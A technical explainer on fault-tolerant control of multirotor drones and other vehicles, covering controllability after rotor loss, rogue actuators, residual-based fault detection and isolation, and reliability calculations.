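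A short calculation by hand explains it. Suppose that rotor 1, at the front, has failed, and write f2 for the lift of rotor 2, and so on. Rotors 2 and 6 are half as far forward as rotor 1, rotors 3 and 5 are equally far back, and rotor 4 is at the very back, where its lift counts double. To keep the nose level, the drone needs

f2 + f6 = f3 + f5 + 2 × f4

A rotor also twists the drone in the direction opposite to its own spin. To keep its heading, the drone therefore needs equal lift from the rotors that turn each way:

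f2 + f4 + f6 = f3 + f5

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 3 × f4 = 0, so rotor 4 must stop. The drone can still hover on the other four rotors, at 3.76 newtons each. However, rotor 4 is now the only rotor that can change one combination of pitch rate and yaw rate, and it can change it in only one direction. If a gust changes that combination in the same direction, the drone cannot undo the change.

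On the healthy drone, rotor 1 pushes this mixture in the other direction. The pair also limits the healthy index to 1.4861, which is exactly how far either rotor can push the mixture. A partial fault therefore lowers the index in proportion to the lift lost. If rotor 1 keeps half its lift, the index halves to about 0.74 and the drone remains controllable.

In the PPNNPN layout, rotors 2 and 3 both turn the other way, so the heading equation becomes f2 + f5 = f3 + f4 + f6. With rotor 1 dead, the drone can now hover with rotor 4 at 1 newton and the others between 2.8 and 4.3. All five thrusts are well away from their limits, so the drone can increase or decrease any of them to counter a gust. Du and colleagues explain this more visually, noting that four of the remaining rotors form an ordinary quadrotor, symmetric about the centre of mass.

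If rotor 5 or 6 fails in this layout, the balances leave only rotors 1 and 4 to carry the weight. Each would have to lift 7.5 newtons, which is more than it can. The published index is 0 for both this drone and the PNPNPN hexacopter, but after a failure the PNPNPN hexacopter can at least hover in still air, and this drone cannot. The new layout also lowers the healthy index by about a quarter. That seems a reasonable trade for being able to survive the loss of any one of four of the six rotors, but a designer who expects strong gusts and few failures might disagree.

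The size of the index depends on the units, because it mixes newtons of thrust with newton-metres of torque. If Du and colleagues had measured torque in newton-centimetres, the index for the same healthy PNPNPN drone would be about 15 instead of 1.4861. Comparing 0.72 on one drone with 0.45 on another therefore means little. The sign does not depend on the units. A positive index means that control is possible, and an index of zero or less means that it is not.

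### Giving up the heading

"Uncontrollable" here means that the drone can't control all eight numbers in the model, but a drone can land without controlling yaw, the direction it faces. Du, Quan and Cai (2013), in *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters*, had already proved that the PNPNPN hexacopter becomes uncontrollable after losing any rotor. When they removed yaw from the model, the drone was controllable again, provided that each rotor could lift more than 5/18 of the drone's weight.

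The fraction comes from how the software divides the lift among the rotors. The standard method chooses the rotor lifts with the smallest sum of squares. With one rotor dead, its two neighbours then carry 5/18 of the weight each, the next pair carry 1/6 each, and the opposite rotor carries 1/9. For the 1.535 kg hexacopter, the neighbours must each produce 4.18 newtons, below their limit of 6.125. The torques no longer cancel, so the drone turns faster and faster until air drag balances them. With the drag that Du and colleagues chose to match their flight data, this happens at about one turn every four seconds.

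They also simulated a drone whose rotors could each lift only 4.9/18 of its weight, and it went out of control. This bound applies only to the sharing method, though. The drone would also balance if each of its four rotors carried a quarter of the weight, so a different method could have kept it in the air. Papers on fault tolerance contain both proofs that a particular scheme fails and stronger proofs that the vehicle cannot produce enough force under any scheme.

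*Octocopter Design* (2022) includes a calculation for a 1.32 kg quadcopter that hovers with its rotors at 569 radians per second, out of a maximum of 840. If any one motor fails, no combination of rotor speeds gives the thrust and torques needed for an ordinary hover. If the front rotor stops, for example, the rear one must stop too or the drone tips over, and the remaining two turn the same way, so nothing cancels their torque. *Fundamental Actuation Properties of Multirotors* (Michieletto, Ryll and Franchi, 2018) derives general conditions under which a drone can lose propellers and still hover without drifting or spinning. A standard quadrotor cannot do this, but it can stay in one place if it is allowed to spin.

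Mueller and D'Andrea (2014), in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter despite the complete loss*, showed how. Their controller gives up the full orientation and steers only the direction of one axis, fixed in the drone's body, about which the drone spins freely. They call this direction the reduced attitude. For a 0.50 kg quadrotor without its fourth propeller, they chose a steady state in which rotors 1 and 3 lift 2.05 newtons each and rotor 2, opposite the dead one, lifts 1.02. The spin about the drone's own vertical settles where air drag balances the leftover torque:

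spin rate = κ × (f1 + f3 − f2) ÷ γ

Here κ is the torque that a propeller produces per newton of lift (0.0169) and γ is the drag coefficient (0.00275). The result is about 18.9 radians per second, or three turns a second.

Rotor 2 has no partner to balance it, and would flip a drone that was not spinning. On the spinning drone, its unbalanced thrust provides exactly the torque needed to keep the direction of the drone's angular momentum rotating, so the spin axis stays vertical. The drone's body leans about 17 degrees from this axis. Its total thrust of 5.12 newtons leans by the same angle, and the vertical part equals the drone's weight. The horizontal part carries the drone around a circle with a radius of 8 millimetres. To move the drone elsewhere, the controller varies the rotor lifts to tilt the spin axis, and the thrust pulls the drone in the direction of the tilt.

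Mueller and D'Andrea used the ordinary rank condition to prove that the reduced attitude is controllable near this steady state. The rank condition is valid here because every rotor runs well inside its range of 0.2 to 3.8 newtons and can either increase or decrease its thrust, which Du and colleagues' extra condition is meant to ensure.

The same approach covers the loss of two opposite propellers, where the remaining two produce 2.45 newtons each and the vehicle spins at 30.1 radians per second. The rank condition still holds except for certain combinations of inertia and rotor speed. A steady hover is also mathematically possible with only one propeller left, but it requires 5.37 newtons from a rotor that can produce only 3.8, so Mueller and D'Andrea could show this case only in a simulation with a rotor twice as strong. They flew the other two cases with a real quadrotor. They did not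 analyse the loss of two neighbouring propellers.

These proofs apply close to the steady spin, and a drone that has just lost a propeller is not spinning yet. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) treats this as a separate problem, in which the drone must reach the spinning hover from any orientation, turning rate and position. Mueller and D'Andrea's drone ran only two opposite propellers for the first 0.62 seconds, until it was turning fast enough for the main controller to take over. Their controllability proof does not cover this period.

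### Staying on a path with three rotors

An inspection drone flying between steel beams must be able to follow its path after a rotor fails, not just hover, since even a short detour could cause a collision. Al Lawati and Akhtar proved in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (September 2026) that a quadrotor with one dead rotor can stay on a chosen path, a property they call path invariance. If the drone is on the path when the rotor fails, moving along it and suitably oriented, it never leaves. If it starts slightly off the path, its distance from the path shrinks exponentially. The proof uses the full nonlinear equations of motion, so it does not depend on small tilts or a particular spin rate.

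The controller represents the path as the line where two surfaces meet. A horizontal circle, for example, is where an upright cylinder meets a level plane. With three rotors, the controller can set the thrust and two torques, which together determine the third torque. Al Lawati and Akhtar use the thrust to keep the drone on one surface (the plane, in the example). This takes a single line of algebra because thrust affects acceleration directly. A torque changes the turning rate, which changes the tilt, which changes the direction of the thrust, so they differentiate the other equations four times before the torques appear. They then solve for the two torques that keep the drone on the second surface and move it along the path at the desired speed. Nothing is left to control yaw, but they prove that the spin remains bounded.

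In a test of the controller in Drake, a physics simulator for robots, a 3 kg quadrotor flew around a circle with a 5-metre radius at 1.5 metres per second. It lost a rotor after 20 seconds but stayed on the circle.

Their title promises "provable safety guarantees", and by safety they mean staying on the path. The guarantee is local, so it covers only a neighbourhood of the path, and they do not calculate its size. They assume that a separate system detects the failure reliably and that the switch to the three-rotor controller is instantaneous. They also place no upper limit on thrust or torque, although real rotors have one, and that limit is why the spinning hover on one propeller fails. The model also includes an adjustable damping torque about all three axes. Three rotors cannot supply a chosen thrust and three independent torques at once, so on a real drone some of this damping would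 presumably have to come from the air. The result offers a stronger guarantee than the earlier ones, but its model is less like a real drone.

### An actuator that works against the vehicle

An actuator that keeps running but no longer responds to commands is harder to handle than the stopped rotors considered so far. In July 2021, a software fault fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes, while other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel.

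Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, use this case to motivate a general theory. They allow the rogue actuator to produce any output within its full range and to change it at any moment. Robust control, the usual theory for unknown disturbances, does not cover a rogue thruster at full power because it requires disturbances to be much smaller than the controls. Bouvier and Ornik assume that sensors measure the output of every actuator in real time, including the rogue one, so the controller can respond to the rogue actuator's current output but has no information about its future output. They call a vehicle resilient if it can reach every target whatever the rogue actuator does.

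Bouvier and Ornik reduce this contest to an ordinary control problem. The working actuators must reserve some capacity to cancel the rogue actuator's worst output, and Bouvier and Ornik call the rest the set Z. Building on a theorem by Otomar Hájek, they prove that the damaged vehicle can reach a target against every possible rogue output exactly when an imaginary vehicle, with no rogue actuator and only Z to steer with, can reach the same target in the same time.

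The remaining step is to check whether the imaginary vehicle's own dynamics can produce deviations that a limited force cannot correct. This depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the vehicle moves without control. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, some deviation grows by itself, as in the balancing example, and once it is large enough no limited force can reverse it. The deviation dies out if the real part is negative.

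If Z allows some push in every direction of the state, the damaged vehicle can return to its resting state from anywhere if and only if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. It can reach every target only if all the real parts are exactly zero. This condition is stricter because a tendency to settle also resists motion away from rest. Water drag, for instance, helps a submersible stop but limits its speed. Bouvier and Ornik acknowledge that most systems fail the stricter condition, so for these they calculate a region that the vehicle can certainly reach.

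When Z has fewer dimensions than the state space, they add a rank condition and a condition on the directions in which Z can move the state. These conditions and Du and colleagues' test for multirotors both come from a 1972 theorem by R. F. Brammer on controls that cannot act freely in both directions.

### How much slower, and at what cost in energy

A damaged vehicle that can still reach its target may arrive too late. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) measures this delay. The nominal reach time is the shortest time in which the healthy vehicle can reach a target. The malfunctioning reach time is the shortest time in which the damaged vehicle can reach it when the rogue actuator's inputs cause the greatest possible delay. Quantitative resilience is the smallest ratio of nominal to malfunctioning reach time over all targets. A value of 1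 means that the malfunction causes no delay, and a value near 0 means that some targets take far longer to reach.

A hypothetical underwater vehicle moves along a straight line using three equal thrusters, each able to push forwards or backwards, and its speed is proportional to their total push. With all three working, its top speed is 3 units. If the vehicle loses control of one thruster, the worst case is that that thruster pushes backwards at full power. One of the other two then has to cancel it, which leaves one to move the vehicle. Its top speed falls to a third, every journey takes up to three times as long, and the quantitative resilience is 1/3. If the thruster had merely stopped, the vehicle would have kept two thirds of its top speed.

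If a vehicle has only two thrusters and one goes rogue, the healthy thruster can cancel it and hold the vehicle in place, but cannot guarantee that the vehicle will get anywhere. In general, a vehicle with n thrusters on a line keeps a fraction (n − 2)/n of its speed after losing one, so it needs four thrusters to keep half its speed and ten to keep 80%.

Real vehicles push in several directions at once, and calculating the ratio directly from its definition would mean solving four nested optimisation problems. For driftless systems, which stop as soon as the actuators do, Bouvier and colleagues reduce this to a single linear optimisation when one actuator is lost. They prove that the worst output from the lost actuator is a constant push at full power and that the worst target lies along the line of that push. For systems with their own dynamics, the reach times have no exact formula, so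 Bouvier and Ornik derive upper and lower bounds on the ratio for vehicles whose deviations die out by themselves.

The most practical result for designers is in an earlier paper, Bouvier and Ornik's *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020), which shows that a driftless vehicle can withstand a rogue actuator only if it has more actuators than quantities to control. This condition is not sufficient, because the two thrusters on a line meet it, with two actuators for one quantity, and still cannot withstand a rogue one. The paper also gives a full test for actuators limited in total energy instead of peak force. If B lists the effects of the working actuators and C those of the rogue one, the matrix BBᵀ − CCᵀ must be positive definite, which roughly means that the working actuators outweigh the rogue one in every direction. Three thrusters on a line pass, since 2 − 1 = 1, but two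 fail, since 1 − 1 = 0.

A rogue actuator wastes energy as well as reducing the vehicle's speed. In *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025) examine how much extra energy the vehicle needs to reach its target by a fixed time. They measure energy by squaring each actuator's output, including the rogue one's, and adding it up over the journey. Suppose the three-thruster vehicle has ten seconds to cover a distance that requires only a sixth of its healthy top speed. With all thrusters working, it uses about 0.8 units of energy. If one thruster pushes backwards at full power throughout, the other two use 11.25 units and the rogue one uses 10, about 25 times as much in total. A small battery could run out long before the vehicle arrived, even though the journey is possible according to the reach-time test.

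Padmanabhan and Ornik's method covers nonlinear vehicles, but only approximately. They estimate the energy from the average value of each control signal, and in an academic example the estimate was not overly cautious. Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications*, return to linear models but allow more complicated tasks, written in a formal language for statements about time. For example, the vehicle might have to reach one region within 20 steps and then remain inside another for 50. They calculate the extra energy for each task using quadratic programs, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly, and add the amounts for consecutive tasks. They demonstrated the method on models of a fighter jet and a small ground robot. The method would suit the kind of specification that Knight and Sullivan proposed, since each level of service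 could have its own energy budget.

### Exact models, known faults and instant response

These results are all proofs about equations, which describe a real vehicle only roughly. Du and colleagues' model is linear and ignores air drag, which is reasonable near hover but becomes steadily less accurate as the drone tilts or spins. Mueller and D'Andrea had to add the motors' 0.015-second lag to their model because the lag strongly affected the drone's behaviour. Even then, the drone that had lost one propeller spun about its own vertical axis at 13.7 radians per second, compared with the 18.9 they had calculated. The proof was still useful because the controller kept correcting the difference, which kept the drone in the air.

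A model error matters most when the margin is small. An index of 1.4861 leaves plenty of room for a rotor that is 5% weaker than specified, but a hover that needs 98% of the available lift does not. Negative results are often less sensitive to such errors. The PNPNPN hexacopter fails because of its geometry and its rotors' spin directions, and no plausible error in the mass or the drag would change that.

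The proofs also assume that the fault has already been identified. Du and colleagues set the failed rotor's effectiveness to zero by hand, Al Lawati and Akhtar assume a reliable detector, and Bouvier and Ornik assume a sensor on every actuator. Small drones often lack such sensors. None of the proofs covers a failed position or orientation sensor, because they all assume the vehicle's state is known.

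Instant response is the hardest assumption to satisfy. When Mueller and D'Andrea's quadrotor hovers normally, each rotor produces 1.23 newtons of lift at the end of a 17-centimetre arm. If one rotor stops and the other three keep producing the same thrust, the imbalance gives the drone an angular acceleration of about 65 radians per second squared. The drone tilts by 19 degrees after a tenth of a second and by 75 degrees after two tenths, when its thrust points almost sideways.

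## Calculating whether a fault is noticed in time

Software on a quadrotor has less than 0.2 seconds to find a stopped rotor before the drone tips almost onto its side. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, list four tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds the component, identification determines the fault's type and severity, and recovery adapts the controller to the fault. The first three make up fault detection and diagnosis, and the time they take reduces the time left for recovery.

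### From prediction to alarm

Some checks need no model. A watchdog timer detects a sensor that stops sending data, and a range check rejects a height of minus 50 metres. Neither can detect a reading that is plausible but wrong, because that requires a prediction to compare the reading with.

Take a drone whose gyroscope measures its turning rate, ω, and whose magnetometer measures its heading, m, ten times a second. The software keeps an estimate of the heading, h. At each step k it calculates

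prediction: p(k) = h(k − 1) + 0.1 × ω(k)

residual: r(k) = m(k) − p(k)

correction: h(k) = p(k) + L × r(k)

Engineers call this arrangement an observer. The gain L, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward each new measurement. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates L from the assumed noise in the model and the sensors. Suppose L has settled at 0.1 and a healthy drone's residual varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 degree.

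The software raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction. For noise that follows a bell curve, *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate of 31.7% at a threshold of 1σ, 4.6% at 2σ, 0.3% at 3σ and 0.01% at 4σ. Even at 3σ, a drone that makes 36,000 checks an hour would raise about 100 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 6σ reduces this to one in roughly 14,000 hours.

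The higher threshold misses more faults. Suppose the drone passes a steel beam and its magnetometer suddenly reads 5 degrees too high. The first check has a 98% chance of catching this with a threshold of 3 degrees, but only a 16% chance with a threshold of 6 degrees. Later checks help little because the correction step pulls the estimate toward the wrong reading, so the expected residual shrinks from 5 degrees to 4.5, then to 4.05, and so on. With the higher threshold, the alarm has only about a one in four chance of ever going off. After a few seconds the residual is almost back to normal and the estimated heading is wrong by nearly 5 degrees. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), which concerns a drone that navigates without satellites, also warns that the residual can be small when the actual error is large.

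Designers can also start from the error rates they will accept. *IM-GIV* (2024), a monitoring scheme for vehicles that combine satellite, inertial and camera data, allows a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour and a missed-detection probability of 1 in 1,000, and derives the threshold from the false-alarm probability. In the heading example, these probabilities give a threshold of about 6.3 degrees. The first check would then have the required probability of catching a fault only if the fault were larger than about 9.4 degrees.

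Another remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that if each check has a false-alarm probability α and the checks are independent, requiring K consecutive alarms lowers the probability to about α^K and delays detection by at least K − 1 checks. Three alarms in a row at 3σ would reduce the 100 false alarms an hour to one in about 1,400 hours, for a delay of 0.2 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a heading sensor but too long for a quadrotor that has lost a rotor. Independence is also doubtful, since a gust that disturbs one residual usually disturbs the next few.

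Detecting faults in real data can be much harder than a bell curve suggests. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares four detectors on recordings from a six-rotor drone with slightly damaged blades. The best of them had a false-alarm rate of 20.4% when it detected 80% of the damage and 69.4% when it detected 95%. The paper also reports catching 93% of the more severe damage at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the two tests differed. It describes the 20.4% rate as acceptable for a monitoring system in which missed faults do more harm than false alarms. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm prompts an inspection, but hardly if it shuts down a rotor.

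### Why a slow drift hides

Now suppose the magnetometer drifts upward by 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.02 degrees per step. Each correction moves the estimate along with the drift, and the expected residual settles at

drift per step ÷ L = 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 degrees

The residual stays at a fifth of its normal noise however long the drift continues, even though the heading is wrong by nearly 12 degrees after a minute. A sudden 12-degree error would have set off the alarm at once.

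Averaging the residuals makes a steady offset easier to detect because it reduces random noise. The average of 225 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.067 degrees, a third of the offset, so the drift starts to become detectable. Collecting them takes 22.5 seconds, and by then the sensor has drifted by 4.5 degrees. Methods for detecting forged satellite signals, which can gradually pull a vehicle off course, have the same problem. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites one that accumulated residuals over a window and took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the reported position would have moved 75 metres. An earlier test for ground vehicles with cheap inertial units took three minutes.

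Kabaoglu and Sariel cite work that identifies stuck and drifting sensors as especially difficult. If a drone holds its heading, a frozen magnetometer gives a residual near zero until the drone turns. A working sensor always shows some noise, so a reading that stays exactly constant is suspicious.

### Finding the faulty part and the size of the fault

A residual depends on every input used to calculate it. In the heading example, a gyroscope that reads 0.2 degrees per second too low produces the same sequence of residuals as the drifting magnetometer, but the consequences are very different. With the bad gyroscope, the magnetometer keeps correcting the estimate, which stays within 0.2 degrees of the true heading.

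With a third source of heading, such as a satellite receiver with two antennas, the software can isolate a fault. It compares the sensors in pairs, and each fault produces its own pattern of alarms, or signature.

| Faulty sensor | Magnetometer against gyroscope | Satellite heading against gyroscope | Magnetometer against satellite heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| Magnetometer | Alarm | – | Alarm |
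| Satellite heading | – | Alarm | Alarm |

Crestani and colleagues used residual signatures to diagnose hardware and software faults on a small wheeled robot built for office deliveries. They complain that most research on robot diagnosis covers only sensors and actuators, leaves out multiple and transient faults, and ignores how diagnosis connects to recovery. Two simultaneous faults would set off all three alarms in the table, so the signature would no longer identify either sensor.

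A more powerful method runs one Kalman filter for each assumed fault. One filter assumes that everything works, another that the magnetometer has an offset, another that a motor has lost half its thrust. All of them receive the same data, and the filter whose assumption is closest to the truth should have the smallest residuals. After each measurement, the software updates the probability of every assumption:

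new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of that filter's residual

Suppose the probability of a magnetometer fault is 1 in 1,000 before a measurement. The measurement then gives a residual of 5σ in the filter that assumes no fault and zero in the filter that assumes the fault. This measurement is about 270,000 times as likely with the fault as without it, so it raises the probability of a fault to 99.6%.

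This certainty depends on the list of assumptions being complete. Verhaegen and colleagues point out that these methods usually cover a finite number of anticipated faults. If the true fault lies between two listed ones, blending their controllers can make the vehicle unstable. The list also grows quickly when it includes simultaneous faults. Ten sensors need ten filters for single faults and another 45 to cover every possible pair.

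Some filters estimate the size of a fault directly by treating it as one more unknown in the vehicle's state. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design*, tested this in a simulation of a 36.8-kilogram twin-engine aircraft. They used an unscented Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models by passing a small set of sample states through the equations of motion. The filter estimated the aircraft's speed, pitch and thrust 100 times a second. When they removed 50% or 70% of the engine power, it flagged the fault within seconds.

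The controller then received a new upper limit on thrust, equal to the filter's estimate plus two standard deviations. The margin matters because, as Verhaegen and colleagues explain, a diagnosis is least precise just after the fault and improves as data comes in. After the 70% loss, the aircraft could not reach its highest planned altitude and cruised lower, but it never slowed to its stall speed. The simulation covers only forward, vertical and pitching motion, so it leaves out the yaw that would follow if one wing engine failed.

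Other researchers pass the residuals to a neural network. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) cites one such combination, which diagnosed sensor faults in simulation with up to 99.6% accuracy but still needed testing in real flight. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate in service. If the remaining 0.4% were all false alarms, a system that classified its data ten times a second would raise 144 an hour.

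### Identical sensors that fail together

Majority voting needs neither a model nor a list of faults, but it depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If each of three identical sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. If 5% of failures have a cause that makes all three sensors fail together, such as ice, vibration or a software bug, the chance rises to about 5 in a million, more than 160 times as high. Halving the share of failures with a common cause halves this figure, while adding a fourth identical sensor barely changes it.

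Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, but they are harder to compare. For example, an aircraft can check its airspeed probe against the ground speed from its satellite receiver, but the two differ by the wind. If the wind is unknown and may reach 10 metres per second, the threshold for declaring a fault has to be at least that high, and smaller faults in the probe go unnoticed.

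Satellite receivers have a built-in version of this comparison. A receiver needs four satellites to solve for its position and clock error. A fifth lets it check whether the measurements are consistent, and a sixth lets it work out which one is faulty. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes how newer methods use several satellite systems to handle simultaneous faults but need more computation. It also disputes the usual assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Large errors are more common than the curve predicts, so a threshold based on it gives more false alarms than its designer calculated.

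### What the remaining sensors cannot determine

After the software switches off a faulty sensor, the remaining sensors may not be enough to determine the vehicle's state. A quantity is observable if the measurements and commands together determine its value. Observability is the sensor counterpart of controllability, which concerns actuators. *Fault Tolerant Dynamic Task Assignment for UAV-based Search Teams* (2024) distinguishes a milder case, in which a drone is no longer observable but is still detectable. The quantities its sensors can't determine then settle on their own, so the estimate eventually becomes correct.

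Without satellite navigation, the error in a drone's position does not level off. The digital-twin paper explains that when its drone loses the satellite signal, heading is still constrained by the magnetometer, height relative to the start by the barometer, and airspeed by the pitot tube, a forward-facing pressure probe. The drone loses absolute position, and also ground speed unless it has an independent measurement of the wind. Even if its airspeed were known exactly, an unmeasured wind of 5 metres per second could carry it 300 metres off course in a minute.

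Inertial sensors can bridge a short gap in satellite positioning. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) shows that the uncertainty of a drone's position estimate stays bounded with satellite positioning and is expected to grow without it. The paper uses the term "escape time" for how long the error takes to become too large. With a constant accelerometer bias, the position error is half the bias times the square of the time. A bias of 0.05 metres per second squared gives an error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. If the drone can tolerate 10 metres, it has 20 seconds to land or find another source of position.

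Orientation is easier to keep track of. *A Nonlinear Observer for Air-Velocity and Attitude Estimation* (Nyoba Tchonkeu, Berkane and Hamel, 2025) presents an observer that estimates a drone's full orientation and its velocity through the air from inertial data, a pitot tube, a barometer and a magnetometer. The paper also derives the conditions under which these quantities are observable and suggests using those conditions to plan the flight path. A drone that loses a sensor might therefore need to fly differently to keep its estimates accurate.

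*AMZ Driverless* (2019) describes a test in which measurements were removed one after another from the model of a driverless racing car, checking each time whether the rest still determined all nine states. The test showed that the car needs at least one velocity measurement. If every velocity sensor fails, the car's software switches to a simpler model that assumes almost no wheel slip. This lets the estimator degrade gracefully, though the assumption is least accurate when the car corners at its limit.

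Losing a sensor also makes the next fault harder to detect. During a dropout the filter can only predict, so its uncertainty grows, and a residual that would previously have indicated a fault now falls within the expected range. The multi-robot scheme in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* stops declaring new faults once an outage exceeds a set length.

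### Missed faults outweigh second failures

Coverage, the probability that a fault is correctly detected and handled once it occurs, combines all of this into one number. Take a drone with six rotors and suppose, for illustration, that each fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour and that coverage is 0.95. The probability of a failure that the drone does not handle is

6 × 0.0001 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.00003

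or 3 in 100,000 per hour. For comparison, there are 15 possible pairs of rotors, and the probability that both rotors of some pair fail during the same hour is

15 × 0.0001² = 0.00000015

Unhandled single failures are 200 times as likely as a second failure. Raising coverage to 0.99 would cut them to 6 in a million, but the two would become equally likely only if coverage reached 0.99975. A designer should therefore probably improve diagnosis before adding a seventh and eighth rotor.

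The calculation assumes that the drone can fly after any single failure once it has detected the failure. But if the PPNNPN hexacopter has to hold its heading, the loss of rotor 5 or 6 is fatal even with perfect diagnosis. This adds 2 in 10,000 per hour to the probability of a crash, far more than missed faults add.

The 0.95 is also much harder to establish than the rest. It depends on the size of the fault, the threshold, the weather and how soon the drone becomes unrecoverable. Flight tests can measure some of this. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports tests in which rotors were stopped in flight and the drone had to detect the failure itself.

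### When coverage is not a single number

Hu and Seiler (2015), in *Pivotal Decomposition for Reliability Analysis of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, developed a method for cases in which a fixed coverage value is misleading. Their vehicle can switch to a backup controller only once, so if a false alarm triggers the switch, the vehicle will be using the wrong controller when a real failure occurs later. If the detectors on the other actuators have a 3% chance of a false alarm over an hour, coverage falls by about three percentage points between the start and the end of the flight. Coverage is also correlated between actuators, because an alarm for one prevents the correct response to another, and a single gust can disturb several residuals.

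The study uses the Ultra Stick 120, a 7.4-kilogram research aircraft. The original design has four actuators, which move two ailerons (which roll the aircraft), an elevator and a rudder. Each actuator has an estimated failure probability of 0.0025 per hour. In simulations, the aircraft cannot fly safely after losing any one of them, so its own failure probability is about 0.01 per hour. The new design splits the elevator and the rudder in half and gives each half its own actuator, for a total of six. The main controller can tolerate the loss of either half of the rudder. Each of the other four actuators has a fault detector and a backup controller.

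Hu and Seiler sort flights by which actuators have failed by the end of the hour, and ask how each case could lead to a loss. They do not estimate coverage.

- If two or more actuators fail, the aircraft is lost whatever the diagnosis does.
- If only half of the rudder fails, the aircraft is lost only if a false alarm switches it to a backup controller that needs the failed half.
- If only one of the four monitored actuators fails, the aircraft is lost if the detector misses the deadline, if an earlier false alarm has already used up the switch, or if the detectors blame the wrong actuator.

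Adding up these cases gives an approximate formula:

P(loss) ≈ P(two or more fail) + 2qF + 4q(M + F + W)

Here q is the probability that one actuator fails, F the probability of a false alarm during the hour, M the probability of missing the deadline, and W the probability of blaming the wrong actuator. If F, M and W are all 1 in 1,000, the result is about 13 in 100,000 per hour. Double failures contribute 9.3 in 100,000 of this, which better diagnosis cannot remove. The amount of calculation grows in proportion to the number of actuators, even though six actuators can fail in 63 different combinations.

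The deadline is the longest delay after which the backup controller can still recover the aircraft. Simulations can determine it, but Hu and Seiler simply chose ten samples, or 0.2 seconds, for their example. A sensor measures the position of each control surface, and the residual is the difference between the measured position and the one a model predicts. A failure adds a fixed offset to the noise in the residual.

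| Design | Probability of loss per hour |
|---|---|
| Four actuators, no fault tolerance | 1 in 100 |
| Twelve actuators, three per surface with voting | 7.5 in 100,000 |
| Six actuators, threshold far too low | 1.25 in 100 |
| Six actuators, threshold far too high | 1 in 100 |
| Six actuators, offset of 10σ and a suitable threshold | 9.3 in 100,000 |

Six actuators are almost as reliable as twelve if the threshold is well chosen. If it is very low, the fault-tolerant aircraft is less reliable than the original, because it has two more parts that can fail and false alarms use up its only switch. One poor detector also makes the aircraft much less reliable. If a failure in one of the monitored actuators produces an offset of only 3σ, no threshold brings the probability of loss below about 2.5 in 1,000, even with the other three detectors at their best. If the offset is 6σ, the probability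 returns to 9.8 in 100,000.

Hu and Seiler checked their formulas against random simulations, which took up to 40 hours of computing for a single threshold. The results agreed closely, but both calculations use the same simple model. The example assumes that noise is independent over time and between detectors, so it does not test the kind of correlation a gust would cause. The method can include such correlation in principle, but Hu and Seiler leave the harder calculations to future work. They had also not yet designed and validated the backup controllers.

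### Slower recovery as a warning

All these calculations need a model of the healthy vehicle. A group at Delft University of Technology has been testing a warning sign that doesn't need one. The sign is called critical slowing down, and it comes from ecology and climate science. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

An unstable balancing loop that needs two thirds of its actuator effectiveness to stay stable has almost no margin at 70%. In calm conditions, though, it looks much the same at 70% as it does at 80% or at full effectiveness. After a small push, the healthy loop's swings shrink to about a third of their size in 4 seconds. This takes 10 seconds at 80% effectiveness and 40 seconds at 70%.

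The usual measure of how slowly a system recovers from a deviation is lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the one before it. In a simple system that removes half of every deviation between one reading and the next, it is 0.5. If the system removes only a tenth, it is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as recovery stops. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate it for vehicles. The software records what the controller makes the actuators do (the rotor speeds, on a quadrotor), subtracts a short moving average to remove deliberate manoeuvres, and calculates the correlation over a sliding window at least eight times as long as the one used for the average.

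The first simulations were of a pole balanced on a moving cart. A factor d, where d = 1 is the normal case, multiplied the torque that makes the pole fall. Each setting was simulated 100 times.

| d | Runs in which the pole fell | Mean error in angle (radians) | Median autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0029 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.0103 | 0.83 |
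| 3.0 | 98% | 0.544 | – |

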